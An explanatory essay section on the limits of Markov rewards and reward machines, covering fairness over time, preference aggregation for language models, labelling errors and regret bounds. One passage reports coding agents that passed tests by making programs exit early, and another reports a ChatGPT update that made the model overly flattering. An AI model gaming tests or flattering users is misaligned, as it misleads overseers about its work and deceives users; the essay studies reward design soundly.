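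### Fairness over time

Suppose Bob has one free clinic appointment to give away each day, and Ann and Ben both want it every day. Alice wants them to get equal shares. If the state doesn't record past appointments, a Markov reward can only assign one number to choosing Ann and another to choosing Ben. Over two days, without discounting, Bob then earns the average of what he would get by choosing Ann twice and by choosing Ben twice if he gives them one appointment each, so no Markov reward can rank sharing above both.

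If a program fits a Markov reward to Alice's preferences, the best fit gives Ann and Ben equal rewards. Bob can then give every appointment to Ann and still earn the maximum. He could also toss a fair coin each day, which gives them equal shares in expectation. But over ten days, they would get exactly five each only 25% of the time, and one of them would get eight or more 11% of the time.

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness in a sequence of decisions often depends on history in this way. They distinguish fairness in the long run, at every moment and at regular intervals, among other kinds. The kind Alice wants determines how much memory the reward needs. If neither Ann nor Ben may ever be more than one appointment ahead, four machine states are enough: Ann ahead, Ben ahead, level, and limit exceeded. A machine that gives a reward after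 each ten-day period in which Ann and Ben got five appointments each needs 39 states. If Alice wants to reward Bob whenever the all-time totals are equal, with no limit on how far apart they can get, no finite machine is enough.

A real clinic normally keeps a record of past appointments. If the state includes that record, a Markov reward works. But someone might mistakenly leave it out because each decision seems to concern only the people waiting that day.

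### How far this reaches language models

When a language model chooses its next word, its state is usually the whole text so far, and a program that scores a finished answer can read all of it. The Markov restriction then rules out few tasks. For example, Alice may accept either British or American spelling but not a mixture, which is an XOR task. A reward for each word in isolation can't express this preference, but a score for the complete text can. The same long text almost never recurs as a state, but a neural network can still learn by generalising from similar texts.

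The restriction applies again when the text leaves out something relevant, such as an earlier conversation or conversations with other users. If Alice wants an assistant to recommend two equally good restaurants equally often, no score for individual conversations can rank an even split above always recommending the same one.

Using a single score causes other limits, which remain even if the scorer can read everything. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The Bradley-Terry fit scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the long one, and an assistant that only maximises this score gives everyone the short answer. Including information about the user in the text helps, unless one answer has to serve everyone. Majority votes among three people can also rank three answers in a cycle, like the taxi routes, even if each person has a clear ranking. If every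 majority is two to one, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects more broadly that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. Giving the reward more memory does not answer this objection. The paper instead proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would agree on.

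*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes coding agents that learned to pass tests without solving the task, for example by making a program exit before all the tests had run. A reward machine would not have prevented this, because the problem was a weak grader. Whether the code works is a property of the finished program, and the grader checked it badly.

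In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI chose the wrong rewards and weights, which is not evidence that the class of rewards was too narrow.

### Errors in reward machines

Donnelly and colleagues present their more expressive reward machines partly as a way to reduce misspecification, because a designer can define a task more precisely. But a richer class also contains many more wrong rewards. With three machine states and four possible labels, there are 3¹² = 531,441 ways to assign the transitions, not counting the choice of rewards.

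The reward machine for the coffee task can go wrong in several ways. If Alice draws the arrow for "office" incorrectly, Bob might get his reward and end the task even if he has no coffee. From the corridor, he can then walk straight to the office for a return of 1, which is better than the 0.81 he would get by fetching coffee first. If she forgets to define an event for stepping on decorations, she can't draw an arrow for when Bob breaks one. And if a camera wrongly detects coffee, the machine moves to the wrong state even though every arrow is correct.

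A wrong label can put a reward machine in the wrong state, which can make the rewards wrong at every later step. Under a Markov reward, an error at one step affects only the reward for that step.

Parac and colleagues reduce this problem by assigning probabilities to the machine states. In one of their examples, the agent reaches the coffee but its detector gives this a probability of only 65%, so the agent acts on a 65% chance that it has coffee and a 35% chance that it does not. Their method also learns the machine, so it has to detect when the current one is wrong. If the detectors were perfect, a single successful run that the machine classified as unfinished would be enough to show this. Because detectors make mistakes, the method instead compares the machine's predictions with the outcomes of many runs. If a run succeeded and the machine gave success a probability of p, the error is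 −ln p, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. When the average error is too high, the method learns a new machine.

This check depends on knowing for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or was unfinished. A designer who writes her own machine often has no independent source for this information, because the machine defines success. She would have to judge complete runs herself.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) tests an earlier version of the method at different noise levels, set by the probability that a reported event had really happened. When only the detectors for the first step of the task were unreliable, agents often did as well as those with handwritten machines, but some did worse in the harder tasks at high noise levels. When all three detectors for the coffee task were unreliable, the method worked reliably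 down to a probability of about 75%. At 50%, the experiments did not finish within 24 hours.

A simpler approach is to treat an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. In experiments where reports were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 70% worked well, but with a threshold of 90% the agents misidentified every event and could not learn.

### Machines generated from a sentence

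A language model can now write a reward machine from a short task description. Parac, Ardon and colleagues gave a model 12 such descriptions, including "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", and asked it to produce the event names and then the machines. Over ten runs per task, it included every necessary event, and 114 of the 120 machines behaved exactly like an expert's, while the other six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the event names, all 120 were correct.

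These results are encouraging, and malformed machines are the least worrying failures, because a program can detect one and request another. But the sentences already stated the order of the steps and what to avoid, so the test measured translation, not whether a designer's sentence includes everything she cares about. If Alice asks for coffee and forgets to mention the decorations, even a perfect translation will omit them.

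Parac, Ardon and colleagues also used a vision-language model to detect the events in images and trained agents on recorded runs. For this part, they used the expert's machines. The table gives success rates for five of the tasks.

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine with the model's labels | Machine with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured triangles in order (grid) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
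| Open a drawer and a window (robot arm) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both (robot arm) | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window (robot arm) | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Pick up three balls in order, but never a box (3D rooms) | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Labelling errors clearly lowered the success rate in only one of the 12 tasks, closing and locking. This task requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did least reliably. In the 3D rooms, correct labels barely helped, so most of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as the difficulty of learning the policy.

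The agents needed more than probabilities over machine states to cope with bad labels. On the task of opening the drawer and window, trusting every label gave a success rate of 0.59, and a simpler method that used these probabilities gave 0.49. The full method, which reached 0.98, also used each event's error rate and knowledge of which events are possible at each stage.

Suppose a detector reports an open drawer in 90% of images where the drawer is open and 5% of images where it is closed. If the drawer is open in one image out of 20, the probability that a report is correct is

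(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

If the machine's state implies that the drawer is still locked, the prior probability that it is open is 0, so the report has no effect.

Even rare labelling errors matter when an agent doesn't know how often they occur. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues randomly flipped 2% of the labels in the grid world, agents that trusted every label succeeded in 55% of attempts at a task with ordering rules and 70% at one with objects to avoid. Agents using the full method succeeded in 79% and 85%. But people still have to label some runs by hand to estimate the error rates.

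### How much an approximation loses

Given these difficulties, Alice might prefer to approximate her task with a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate leave open how much she could lose by doing so, including whether one can bound the worst-case regret when a single reward replaces several objectives. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the result of the policy Bob learns, both measured by what Alice really wants.

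Depending on the task, the loss from using a Markov reward ranges from zero to the entire achievable score. If Alice only wants Bob to follow one of the two acceptable XOR policies, she can make π₁₂ the only optimal policy and lose nothing. In the max-min example, a coin toss scores ½, but under any single reward at least one of the pure policies is also optimal, and Bob scores 0 if he learns that one.

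For a history-dependent reward, a simple bound follows from how closely a Markov reward matches it. Suppose the two never differ by more than δ at any step. Then the value of any policy differs by at most δ/(1 − γ). Bob might overvalue the policy he chooses by this much and undervalue the best policy by the same amount, so the regret is at most

2δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a reward error of at most δ = 0.01, Alice loses at most 0.2. In the corridor example, however, the right reward when Bob reaches the office is 1 if he has coffee and 0 if he doesn't. The closest Markov reward is ½ in both cases, so δ is ½ and the bound on the loss is 10, although no policy can earn more than 0.81.

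Counting only arrivals at the office gives a tighter bound. Under the Markov reward of ½, Bob's best policy is to walk back and forth between the middle cell and the office, which gives a discounted total of 5.26 arrivals. Under the best policy for the real task, he arrives once, at time 2, which counts as 0.81 after discounting. The regret is therefore at most ½ × (5.26 + 0.81) ≈ 3.0, which is still far too high to be informative. The actual regret is 0.81, since Bob never fetches the coffee.
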